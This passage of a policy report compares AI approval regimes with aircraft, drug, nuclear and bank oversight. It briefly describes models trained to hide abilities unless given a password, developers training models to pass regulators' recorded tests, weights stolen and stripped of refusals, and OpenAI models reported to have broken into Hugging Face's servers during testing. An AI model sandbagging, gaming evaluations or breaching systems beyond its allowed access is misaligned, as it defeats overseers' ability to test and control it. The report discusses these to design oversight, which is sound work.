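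The authorized representatives' knowledge often stayed inside Boeing. They had to try to resolve questions and difficulties within the company before involving the FAA's experts. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure". The FAA's engineers took so little part in the work that they may have lost the technical insight to assess it.

In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

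Besides the problems with delegation, some of the FAA's own standards had little evidence to support them. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, in which time MCAS, moving the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, would move it only about 1.1 degrees. The international panel found no studies to support the four-second figure, and traced part of it to guidance from 1968. An FAA engineer who had reviewed every document might still have accepted Boeing's assumption because it matched the agency's guidance.

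A closer review might have caught another problem. Boeing had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in 10 million. It reached that figure by multiplying the chance of a system failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions. This allowed the system itself to fail as often as once in 10,000 times. The panel noted that this was not a standard way to show compliance. On both fatal flights, MCAS activated within minutes of take-off.

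### What the FAA took back

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system might fail. The FAA may not delegate decisions about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve each new authorized representative, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with the representatives' work.

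These rules address the facts that the FAA missed with MCAS, but the representatives still work for Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit, which reduced opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA also took back, and later partly returned, the final check that each new aircraft matches its approved design. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production and sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. This lets the FAA compare the quality of aircraft checked by its own inspectors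 with that of aircraft checked by Boeing's. The comparison is better at finding faulty assembly than faulty design, because every aircraft of the same model would share a design fault.

### The case for delegation

Boeing's delegated organisation had more than 30 times as many people as the FAA office that oversaw it. To match Boeing's expertise, the FAA would have to hire hundreds of specialists, many of them from the companies it regulates. Most aviation authorities delegate some of this work for the same reason. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, and it did not call for an end to the practice.

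Flying also remained very safe overall. The panel's chair wrote in October 2019 that the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years. A collision between an army helicopter and a regional jet near Washington ended that American record in January 2025, killing 67 people, but a flaw in the jet's design did not cause it.

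This record makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in general. It is weaker evidence that delegation works for new technology, because most of those flights were on aircraft whose faults engineers had had years to find and fix. Two MAX aircraft crashed within two years of the model entering service. Pilots, air traffic controllers and accident investigators also contributed a lot to the record, so we cannot tell how much of it is due to certification.

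An AI regulator with a few dozen experts would probably have to delegate some testing too. It could reasonably leave familiar tests to the developer's staff if it reran a sample of them to check the results. The 737 MAX case suggests that it should not rely on the developer to say which features are new, or assume that a safety analysis still applies after a late change. It would also need to speak to the company's testers without going through their managers.

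## What does continuous contact with companies add to a one-off decision?

Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft about a year before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. An official who spoke regularly to Boeing's test pilots might have heard about the redesign in time to ask for a new safety analysis. A regulator that only reads a dossier at the end gets the company's account of years of work, and gets it when changing the product or repeating the tests would be most expensive.

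Continuous engagement means regular contact between the regulator and the company from early development through use. It lets the regulator influence tests before anyone has seen the results, and hear about changes while there is still time to respond. Officials also learn what to ask. An engineer's passing remark about an odd result may be more useful than the answers to a standard questionnaire, which covers only the dangers its author thought of.

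### Agreeing what a drug trial will measure

The FDA often begins talking to a company before anyone has taken its new drug. Human trials then come in three phases. In the first, researchers give the drug to fewer than 100 people to find a safe dose. In the second, they give it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. The third can involve 3,000 people and last four years, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, so the meeting between the FDA and the company just before it is especially valuable.

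The company requests this meeting in writing and lists its questions. The FDA aims to hold it within 70 days. The company sends its data at least 50 days before the meeting, and the agency sends preliminary answers at least five days before, so they can spend the meeting on whatever they still disagree about. The FDA then issues official minutes within 30 days, which matter because different reviewers may be in charge by the time the company applies for approval.

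Much of the discussion concerns the endpoint, the outcome that will be used to judge the drug. Measuring many outcomes and reporting the best one is misleading, like repeating a test until the drug passes. If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success by luck, a useless drug has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one apparent success. Naming one outcome in advance keeps the chance at 5 per cent.

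A company can also ask for a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA reviews the plan for a trial and may agree in writing that its design could support approval. The agreement binds the agency unless it later finds "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness" of the drug. Amarin, the maker of the fish-oil drug Vascepa, had an agreement that its trial would measure triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The trial succeeded, but the FDA cancelled the agreement in 2013 because large trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks. A later trial counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events and found 25 per cent fewer among patients taking Vascepa, and the FDA approved the drug for wider use in 2019. The exception delayed that approval for years, but it kept the agency from having to rely on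 a measure it no longer trusted.

### Whether advice improves the evidence

Jan Regnström and colleagues (2010) studied 188 applications that the European Medicines Agency decided between 2004 and 2007. They checked whether companies had followed the agency's advice on the endpoint, the comparison treatment and the statistics. Asking for advice made no detectable difference to the chance of approval, but companies that followed the advice were much more likely to win approval than those that had received none, and companies that disregarded it were much less likely to. Matthias Hofer and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in later applications. More than 80 per cent of the companies that followed the advice won approval, compared with about 40 per cent of those that did not.

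These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit because companies choose whether to follow advice. A company with strong early results can accept a demanding endpoint, while one with a weak drug may prefer an easier one. Large companies also won approval more often, and they can better afford the trials that regulators recommend. The agency that gave the advice also judged the applications, so a high approval rate shows that it received the kind of evidence it had asked for, but doesn't prove that patients got better drugs.

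Another of Hofer's findings avoids most of these problems. The agency considered more than half of the late-stage trial plans it saw inadequate for judging benefits and risks later, and companies then changed nearly two-thirds of those trials. So the advice changed what companies measured, whatever its effect on approvals.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Drug reviewers mostly deal with companies through meetings and documents, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors inside power plants. It sent the first resident inspectors in 1978 and extended the programme to every operating plant after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve there had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor's core melted.

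The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had made the same mistake. They did no serious damage because the reactor was running at low power. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, tried for months to get his superiors to take the event seriously. He finally reached two of the agency's commissioners six days before the Pennsylvania accident.

Each site now has at least two resident inspectors. They have their own office and can enter almost any part of the plant as freely as its employees. Federal rules forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming, unless the inspector asks them to. On a typical day, an inspector checks the control room, reads the overnight logs, attends the meeting where managers plan the day's work and then picks some equipment or a test to watch. The inspectors also read the plant's internal fault reports,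 which may number in the thousands each year. The NRC moves inspectors after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to the staff.

American nuclear plants became much safer after 1979, but it is hard to say how much the resident inspectors contributed, because operator training, equipment and the industry's own inspections also improved. The inspectors did not prevent a near-accident at Davis-Besse in 2002, when workers discovered that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. NRC staff had seen signs of an acid leak, including clogged filters.

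The NRC had also drafted an order in late 2001 to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, because similar reactors had developed cracks. It then let the owner keep running the plant until mid-February. The agency's Inspector General concluded that the NRC had done this largely to limit the owner's costs, and that it seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The owner had needed to show that the plant was safe before opening it, but once it was running, the NRC in practice had to show that it was unsafe.

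### Britain's review of reactor designs

Since 2007, Britain's nuclear and environmental regulators have offered a Generic Design Assessment, which reviews a new reactor design before construction starts. It now has three steps. The regulators and the designer agree on the scope and timetable, then the regulators look for fundamental flaws, and finally they examine the detailed evidence. The process takes about four years, and the designer pays for it. The regulators send the designer queries and more serious objections, and the designer must resolve the gravest to win acceptance.

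In 2009 the regulators objected to the European Pressurised Reactor, the design now under construction at Hinkley Point in south-west England. They thought the computers that ran the reactor were too closely connected to those that would protect it in an emergency. The designers added a backup safety system that does not depend on computers. Such a change costs much less before construction than during it. Even after a design is accepted, construction requires a site licence and other consents, so the regulators can review anything that changes in the meantime.

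### Bank examiners

A bank changes its loans and investments every day, so a regulator that approved it once would know little about its condition a year later. The Federal Reserve assigns dedicated teams to large banks. Each team meets managers regularly, reads internal risk reports and carries out examinations. Some examinations cover the same subject at several banks, which makes unusual practices easier to spot. If examiners find a fault, they usually issue a confidential "matter requiring attention" or, for urgent faults, a "matter requiring immediate attention". A bank that doesn't fix the fault may face a fine or limits on its growth.

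The effect of supervision is hard to measure because examiners spend the most time on the largest and riskiest banks, which could make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) therefore compares banks that rank among the largest in one of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts with similar banks that rank lower in other districts because their neighbours are bigger. Records of examiners' hours show that the top-ranked banks received more attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk.

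The share of troubled loans was roughly 15 to 25 per cent lower at the top-ranked banks, which were supervised more closely. According to Hirtle and colleagues, a 20 per cent increase in examiners' hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings. That reduced a bank's risk about as much as raising its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The difference in risk was largest in downturns. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

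This is better evidence than the drug studies offer, because a bank does not choose its rank to get more supervision. A bank that dominates its district might still be safer for other reasons, such as loyal customers, which the economists tried to allow for but could not rule out. Other researchers similarly found that banks took more risk after nearby supervisory offices closed. These findings don't show which part of supervision helps. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that examiners may strengthen the position of a bank's own risk managers and pass on good practices from other banks.

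### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. Most of its deposits came from technology companies and exceeded the limit for government insurance, so these customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Federal Reserve examiners had identified many of the bank's weaknesses by then.

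| Date | What examiners had found | What the Federal Reserve did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Six weaknesses in how the bank prepared for withdrawals | Told the bank, but put off lowering its governance rating |
| May 2022 | Serious failings in the board, risk management and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | No major new findings | Lowered the bank's ratings and began planning an enforcement agreement |
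| November 2022 | Poor modelling of interest-rate risk | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Withdrawals of $49 billion since January, and likely losses if the bank had to sell bonds | Examiners sent senior officials a memo |

On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March, 99 days after the memo. The enforcement agreement was still a draft. The bank had 31 unresolved findings, which the Federal Reserve (2023) put at three times the average for similar banks.

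The most revealing step is the delay in late 2021, when examiners already thought the bank's governance was deficient. An earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before, and officials decided they needed more evidence to overturn that rating. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls the approach "too deliberative" and focused on accumulating evidence. Staff also told the reviewers that policymakers had come to expect a higher burden of proof from them after 2018.

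An outside review in 2026 gave a different explanation. Michelle Bowman, who now heads supervision at the Federal Reserve, commissioned it from the consultancy Starling. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), Starling found that examiners considered it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. It did not blame the 2018 relaxation of the rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to rewrite history to justify deregulation, and the Federal Reserve has not released the full text. Still, both reviews found that supervisors had important information many months before the collapse and failed to use it in time. Their explanations are compatible, since a higher burden of proof would make a cautious examiner even slower to act.

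Examiners may also have asked for the wrong remedies. Bowman said in October 2026 that none of the 54 findings since 2019 had addressed the bank's core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. That seems too strong, because the official list includes the six findings on withdrawals and one on interest rates. But those seven findings dealt with plans, limits and models, and the 2021 review of withdrawals did not cover how much ready money the bank had. *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), a statement to Congress, similarly argues that supervisors were assertive about processes and neglected the risks that destroyed the bank.

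Examiners must now report to senior officials each month on any matter where they are unsure whether to act. That would have made little difference to Silicon Valley Bank, which failed even though senior officials received the memo in December 2022. A stronger remedy is to set the consequences in advance. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to restrict a bank when its capital falls below set levels. An automatic rule like this can overcome hesitation, but only if it measures the right thing. Silicon Valley Bank never triggered the restrictions because its official capital figure left out losses on bonds it had not yet sold. Those losses exceeded its capital, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

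### How closeness leads to capture

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. Inspectors rely on a company's staff for information, so they may avoid complaints that would make them less helpful. After months of hearing the company's reasons, inspectors may come to see its problems as the managers do. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. Beim found excessive deference to banks, and one person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting work.

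Companies can also complain to an inspector's superiors. In early 2026, Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reported, based on unnamed sources, that supervisors had sidelined some examiners or taken them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. Bowman says the changes to supervision will make examinations fairer and better at finding risks. But if examiners expect to lose their posts over a complaint, they will probably report less, and rotating them would not prevent that.

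The prospect of a job in the industry may influence officials too. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) traced 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry, but this doesn't show whether they had been lenient as reviewers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found more direct evidence among US patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners were also lenient toward other likely employers, and the agency issued lower-quality patents as a result.

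Job prospects can also make officials stricter. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more bank regulators moved to private jobs when enforcement was intense. They attribute this to banks wanting people who understand demanding rules, so an official can become more employable by being a tough expert. Whether job prospects make officials stricter or more lenient overall probably depends on whether employers hire them for their knowledge or to reward leniency.

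### What is known about the remedies

Some of the best evidence on rotating staff comes from a bank in Argentina that regularly reassigned its loan officers. Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini (2010) found that officers who expected to be rotated soon reported more bad news about borrowers, and did so more accurately, because a successor would discover anything they left out. The same should apply to inspectors, but each rotation also loses knowledge. When a new team began supervising Silicon Valley Bank in 2021, it needed considerable time to make its first assessments, and the previous team's favourable rating made a downgrade harder.

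A cooling-off period stops officials from joining a company they have overseen until some time after they leave government. Senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. Such rules affect behaviour, though not always as intended. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied US restrictions that apply only above a certain salary and found an unusual number of officials earning just below it, which suggests that some gave up pay to avoid restrictions on their next job. There is less evidence that cooling-off periods improve officials' decisions, and a long one may discourage experts from joining government.

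Stronger evidence for outside review comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment tested these changes together, so its results don't show which mattered most.

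Outside reviewers are less convincing when the organisation under review selects them and controls what they publish. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reported doubts about Starling's independence before it had finished its work. The FDA also includes expert panels and patients in its exchanges with companies, according to the AI Now Institute.

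### What a small AI regulator could copy

Written agreements about tests would require few staff. Before its main safety tests, a developer could agree with the regulator on which abilities to measure, which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and what result would count as a failure. Testing methods change quickly, so the agreement would need an exception like the one the FDA used with Amarin.

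Resident inspectors might be practical because so few companies build frontier models. The NRC needs more than 100 for its nuclear plants, but placing two at each of six AI developers would require only 12. Even this would be a large commitment for an agency with a few dozen experts, some of whom would have to read the inspectors' reports. But the regulator could learn about internal deployment and late changes to a model as they happened, if inspectors had the same freedom as NRC inspectors to read fault reports and talk to staff.

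Rotating inspectors among AI developers would be harder than rotating them among nuclear plants, because they would carry valuable secrets to a competitor and the developers would object. Inspectors could instead alternate between a company and the regulator's own office. Strict cooling-off rules, which make inspectors wait before taking industry jobs, would make recruitment harder because AI companies already offer the same people far higher salaries.

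A four-year review like Britain's would outlast most AI models. But developers can reuse security, monitoring and containment systems from one model to the next, and a regulator could assess those separately, then again when they change.

An AI regulator with an approval gate would also have an advantage over bank examiners, because developers would need its permission for each new model. If inspectors reported a serious fault in a developer's monitoring, the regulator could withhold the next approval until the developer showed it had fixed the fault.

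## Where would approval gates for AI stand, and what evidence would each require?

Lawmakers have to choose which steps a company needs a regulator's approval to take. In their Ada Lovelace Institute paper, Stein and Dunlop argue that a gate belongs where people can identify a risk but it has not yet spread. This rule suits drugs because most of their dangers spread only once patients can get them, and trials can reveal many of them first.

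No single approval gate would come at the right time for every AI risk, because the risks start and spread at many different points. A model's answers may reinforce racial stereotypes because of its training data, the way the developer cleaned that data, or what users ask for. The phishing skills found in GPT-4 may have come from learning to write code in general, but they could have spread through stolen weights, a public chatbot or another company's product.

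### Five possible gates

| Gate before | What a regulator could know by then | What could already have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Forecasts of the model's abilities, and the security plan | Very little |
| Internal deployment | Test results for the trained model | Theft of the weights, or an accident during testing |
| Public release | Fuller test results, and experience from staff use | Harm from internal use |
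| A major modification | How the changed model compares with the approved one | Harm from the approved version |
| A high-risk use | How the model performs in a particular job | Harm from the model's other uses |

A later gate gives officials better evidence but allows more time for harm to occur. Before training starts, officials have no model to test, but they can inspect the data centre's security. A gate at this stage makes sense because the weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist.

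For large training runs, Stein and Dunlop want developers only to notify the regulator and share information. They put the main gate just before release, which they call "the most obvious point at which risks can proliferate". That was a reasonable choice in 2023, but the same reasoning now supports an earlier gate as well. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 were still being tested internally, so a release gate would have come too late, and even a gate before internal deployment might have. Only conditions on how OpenAI trained and tested the models could have applied in time.

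Stein and Dunlop would add a second gate for high-risk uses, modelled on the FDA's treatment of ready-made software in medical devices. A model that had passed the release gate could go into most products without further review. A company that wanted to use it to help run a power grid would also need the energy regulator's approval, but could reuse the general evidence and test only what was specific to the grid.

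### One model's path to approval

The most detailed plan for these gates is Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe*, which describes a federal agency that would approve frontier models in stages. The table lists what the agency would receive. Governments now get most of this only if a developer volunteers it.

| Stage | Documents | Access and test results |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planned computing power | Informal talks about the design |
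| Before training | Model design, training data, timetable, forecasts of ability, safety and security plans | Inspection of data centres, and the evidence behind the forecasts |
| During training | The plan for the final safety tests | Scores of copies saved during training |
| Before release | Results and arguments for each safety requirement | The complete model, which officials can test themselves |
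| After release | Reports of incidents, near misses and planned changes | New tests as techniques improve, and inspections |

Suppose a developer plans a model called Heron and reports that training will take 3 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That is three times the scheme's threshold, so the developer needs a training authorization. A board of agency officials and independent experts reviews the application.

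In the most unusual part of the application, the developer must forecast how copies of Heron saved at planned points in training will score on agreed tests, with a margin of error. It might predict that Heron will solve 15 per cent of a set of hacking tasks a third of the way through training and 40 per cent at the end, give or take 5 points. These forecasts determine how much security the developer needs. If they are too high, the developer pays for unnecessary protection, and if they are too low, the agency may pause the training. Salvador expects these consequences to encourage accurate forecasts.

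A third of the way through, Heron solves 35 per cent of the tasks. The developer has to revise its forecasts and may have to strengthen its security or stop. The agency now knows that Heron is unusually good at hacking, months before anyone outside could buy it. It also knows that the developer did not expect this, which is a reason to doubt the developer's other predictions.

While training continues, the agency writes a list of requirements that Heron must meet, and the developer writes a plan for testing each one. The list is modeled on the rules for aircraft, which can be as precise as requiring an airliner's emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds special conditions for new features, of which the Airbus A380 had 32. If the saved copies of Heron could browse the web unaided, the agency might require Heron to follow the files in which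 website owners list pages closed to automated visitors.

Salvador considers this list one of the hardest parts of the scheme, because AI regulators lack the decades of experience behind the aircraft rules. He suggests that early versions rely more on broad principles, which would leave more to officials' judgement.

After training, the developer runs the agreed tests. Officials watch some of them and repeat a sample, without revealing in advance which ones. If Heron fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, retrain the model or ask for a narrower release, perhaps only to vetted security companies. Retraining would mean repeating many earlier tests, so a developer might well prefer the narrower release.

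Approval comes with a deployment card that states the permitted conditions, and deploying the model under any other conditions is illegal. The developer must also report incidents, warn the agency before retraining the model, and help retest it as new techniques appear. The agency can fine the developer or withdraw its approval. Internal deployment needs approval too, although the requirements can differ. For instance, the agency might ask for fewer bias tests if only trusted employees will use Heron.

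A dishonest developer could copy Heron when training ends and use the copy secretly, or submit one model and release another. It could also train Heron to seem less capable unless the user types a password, which researchers have shown is possible. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way, installing software in 11 million vehicles to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests. Regulators got the explanation in 2015 from an employee who defied his supervisors. Salvador therefore recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers.

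### Records, access and safety cases

A full test record contains every attempt, including failures, with the version of the model, the tools it had and everything it wrote. If Heron fails a hacking task, what it wrote may show whether it lacked the skill, refused to try or lost its connection to the test computer, which an average score would leave out. Only a lack of skill would be reassuring about what a thief could do with the weights.

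Records describe the tests that the developer chose to run. To run others, officials need access to the model, which can take several forms:

- **Questions and answers:** Officials can do what an ordinary customer can do.
- **A version without refusals:** They can measure what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.
- **Permission to train it further:** They can find out how easily someone could remove those safeguards or add new skills.
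- **The weights and internal calculations:** They can repeat any experiment the developer can, and study how the model produces its answers.
- **Code, documents and staff:** They can examine the systems around the model, such as the monitoring that is supposed to catch misuse.

Salvador wants the regulator to have the complete model. Stein and Dunlop prefer different levels of access for different evaluators, to protect trade secrets and reduce the risk of leaks. A small agency might not have the expertise to learn much from a model's internal calculations. It could probably learn more at first from a version that doesn't refuse requests and a few frank conversations with the developer's engineers.

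Even with test results and access, officials have to work out what the evidence implies. A safety case sets out that reasoning as a structured argument. Engineers already write safety cases for railways and submarines, often as diagrams in which evidence supports smaller claims, and those claims support a main one.

The developer's main claim might be that releasing Heron will not give criminals much help in breaking into computers. Two smaller claims support this: Heron refuses nearly all such requests, and monitoring catches most of the rest. The evidence is red-team results and trials of the monitoring. An official reading the diagram could notice that neither claim applies to a criminal who steals the weights, since a thief can remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring. The developer would then have to add a claim about security, with evidence.

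Some researchers propose giving each claim a probability. If the conclusion depends on five independent claims, each 98 per cent likely to be true, it is only about 90 per cent likely to hold. This calculation can be badly wrong if the claims share a hidden assumption, so officials might learn more from the list of assumptions than from the percentage.

OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had made safety cases part of how it manages frontier risk. The company both writes these arguments and decides whether they are convincing. An outside reviewer might also have missed the false assumption in OpenAI's September safety case, but would have known which claim to test. Along with each safety case, a regulator should ask for the strongest evidence against it.

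### What counts as a new model

Drug regulators approve a particular molecule for particular uses. Carpenter and Ezell list an identifiable product among the conditions that make approval regulation work, and note that the law partly creates such a product through categories such as "investigational new drug". An AI law would need a similar definition. A model's weights are easy to identify because they are a computer file, but developers change them often, and the same weights can become more dangerous when someone connects them to new tools.

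Stein and Dunlop recommend handling changes after approval through plans agreed in advance, which the FDA already uses for medical software. The developer lists the changes it expects to make, and a substantial change outside the plan leads to further checks, such as an outside audit or more red teaming. Requiring a new approval for every change would delay even urgent security fixes, but if no change needed one, developers could get a harmless version approved and then turn it into something else.

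Heron's plan might permit training that corrects factual errors or strengthens refusals, if the new version still passes the safety tests. It might exclude training in laboratory biology and tools for controlling other computers. Under Salvador's scheme, the developer could keep Heron in service during minor safety fixes while officials repeated a sample of tests.

Small changes can add up, as they did with artificial hips and the Boeing 737. If each update is allowed to raise Heron's hacking score by 3 per cent of its previous value, ten updates can raise it by 34 per cent. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every update with the version it originally approved. It would also need a way to check the developer's description of a change, given how Boeing presented MCAS.

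A change plan is less useful when another company modifies the model. If a company trained Heron further on medical records, it would naturally be responsible for that change, but it would have trouble answering for it without the original test results. Approval could therefore require Heron's developer to share those results confidentially.

### Which models and developers it would cover

A regulator cannot examine every AI model, so it needs a way to choose which ones to examine before anyone has tested them. Salvador uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The number of operations is a rough indicator of a model's ability, and developers can estimate it before training. No known model had passed the threshold when he wrote in 2024. The largest had used on the order of 10²⁵ operations, but he cites growth of more than fourfold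 a year, which would produce a tenfold increase in less than two years.

A fixed threshold soon misses dangerous models, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. By one estimate in *Certified Safe*, the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, which would reduce it to one sixty-fourth after four years. Each dollar also buys about four times as much computing power by then, so the cost falls by a factor of about 256. An ability that cost $150 million in 2024 would therefore cost roughly $600,000 in 2028. *Certified Safe* also cites a forecast of $1 million.

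Lowering the threshold to cover such models could bring in hundreds of developers, too many for a small agency to review. Raising it would let dangerous models through. Salvador suggests several tiers, in which smaller projects only file reports and the largest go through the full process. Stein and Dunlop would also consider how many people and products depend on a model, which nobody knows until after release. A threshold for computing power is therefore most useful for deciding who must run a first set of tests. Regulators could then use the results to decide who needs full approval.

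Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies, so officials would need to be more certain before approving a release of this kind. Salvador proposes testing a model with whatever methods people will have once it is released. For a downloadable model, these include further training to remove its refusals. Heron might therefore pass if it ran only as a service on the developer's own computers, but fail if people could download it.

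That would be a real loss for researchers and small companies, who can study and adapt downloadable models without the developer's permission. One compromise is to approve Heron first as a service and allow publication later if monitored use reveals no serious danger. This would be harder for a developer that cannot afford to run the service. Stein and Dunlop suggest that hosting platforms remove dangerous models. Removal can slow their spread but does not affect copies that people already have.

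A national regulator also has little power over training in other countries, but it can require the same evidence from any company that wants to sell in its market, as the FDA does with imported drugs. If a foreign developer publishes the weights instead, the regulator can still ban banks, hospitals and cloud providers from using the model. That might keep an unapproved model out of most large organisations, but criminals would ignore the rule. A gate in one country therefore gives its regulator much better information about companies that want to do business there than about those that don't.

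### Delay, cost and competition

A ten-month review like the FDA's would be too slow for AI. If a developer released a model every four months, it would have finished two successors before officials decided on the first. In Salvador's scheme, most of the planning happens during training, and developers submit each result as soon as they have it. Many AI tests take only hours or days to run, while a large drug trial can take years.

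Salvador expects reviews to get faster with experience, citing a study in which the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Much of that fall followed the introduction of fees and deadlines in 1992, so experience does not explain all of it. An AI agency could reuse standard tests, but it would need new ones whenever a model gained an unfamiliar ability, which is when a hurried review would be most dangerous.

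Fixed costs are a greater burden for small companies. A $10 million set of tests adds 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model but 50 per cent to that of a $20 million one. Stein and Dunlop warn that expensive drug trials can limit competition and keep prices high. Companies that apply often may also get quicker approval because their staff know the process and the officials know them.

Salvador considers this problem easy to solve, because his threshold exempts small projects and fees from large companies could subsidise new companies. His argument is convincing only while frontier models remain expensive. If the agency lowered the threshold to keep up with more efficient methods, the approval requirement would cover smaller companies too.

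The European Medicines Agency has an office that advises small companies and reduces their fees. These companies' approval rate rose from 40 per cent in 2016 to 89 per cent in 2020, and Stein and Dunlop attribute part of the rise to the office. The figures alone cannot show how much the office helped, because the applicants may also have changed.

Approval gates may work better where competition is weaker. Carpenter and Ezell suggest, without claiming proof, that approval regulation may depend partly on an industry having few companies, because officials can then identify them and observe their tests. An agency with 30 experts could get to know five developers well, but not 50. The agency might therefore come to prefer an industry of a few large companies, and those companies would prefer that too.

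### Keeping the dossier secret

An AI dossier would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments because it might include the model's design, its training methods and instructions for getting around its safeguards. Stein and Dunlop want the regulator to have a legal duty of confidentiality. Salvador recommends restricting which officials can access the weights and making them wait before they join a competitor. He points out that the FAA holds valuable aircraft designs that are not regularly stolen.

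The comparison with aircraft is only partly reassuring, because a thief would need a factory to use a stolen aircraft design but can run a stolen model on rented computers. Each additional copy of the model's weights therefore adds to the risk, and a small agency may have weaker security than the developer.

Officials could avoid holding a copy of the model by working on the developer's computers, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. But the developer could then record the regulator's private tests and train its next model to pass them. A secure computer that neither side fully controls might solve this, but someone would have to build it and both sides would have to trust it.

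A regulator could read the training data on site and keep only its notes. It also needs some freedom to share what it learns, because a danger in one company's model may exist in others. The law could let officials warn other developers about a fault without revealing the company's identity or training methods.

### The case for reviewing applications instead

There are good reasons to review finished applications, as the AI Now Institute prefers. An application has a purpose, so officials can check whether it works and compare its benefits with its harms. For example, they can test a tool that helps doctors read X-rays against the diagnoses of experienced radiologists. Showing that a general model writes good software does little to show that it gives safe medical advice. Health and transport regulators also know more about conditions in hospitals and on roads than a new AI agency would.

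Salvador replies that some dangers come from the model itself. A thief can take the weights before any application exists, and a developer can use a model internally without ever selling it. Regulators of applications also tend to lack the access they need to judge the underlying model. These arguments are strong for theft, hacking and help with weapons, where officials can ask about a specific ability without knowing every possible use. They are much weaker for a tool that assesses job applicants or divides up doctors' time, because its harm depends on where and how people use it. A gate for models could therefore cover a short list of severe dangers and leave the rest to each industry's regulators.

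Some critics oppose any FDA-style regime. Carpenter and Ezell report that libertarian groups quickly rejected the idea, and that such critics would rely on self-regulation, duties of care and lawsuits. These tools let developers release useful products without waiting for permission, and they don't require officials to predict which models will be dangerous, which a new agency might often get wrong. Many critics add that regulation slowed nuclear power and could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Salvador takes the concern about losing this lead seriously, but argues that security requirements would also protect it by preventing theft.

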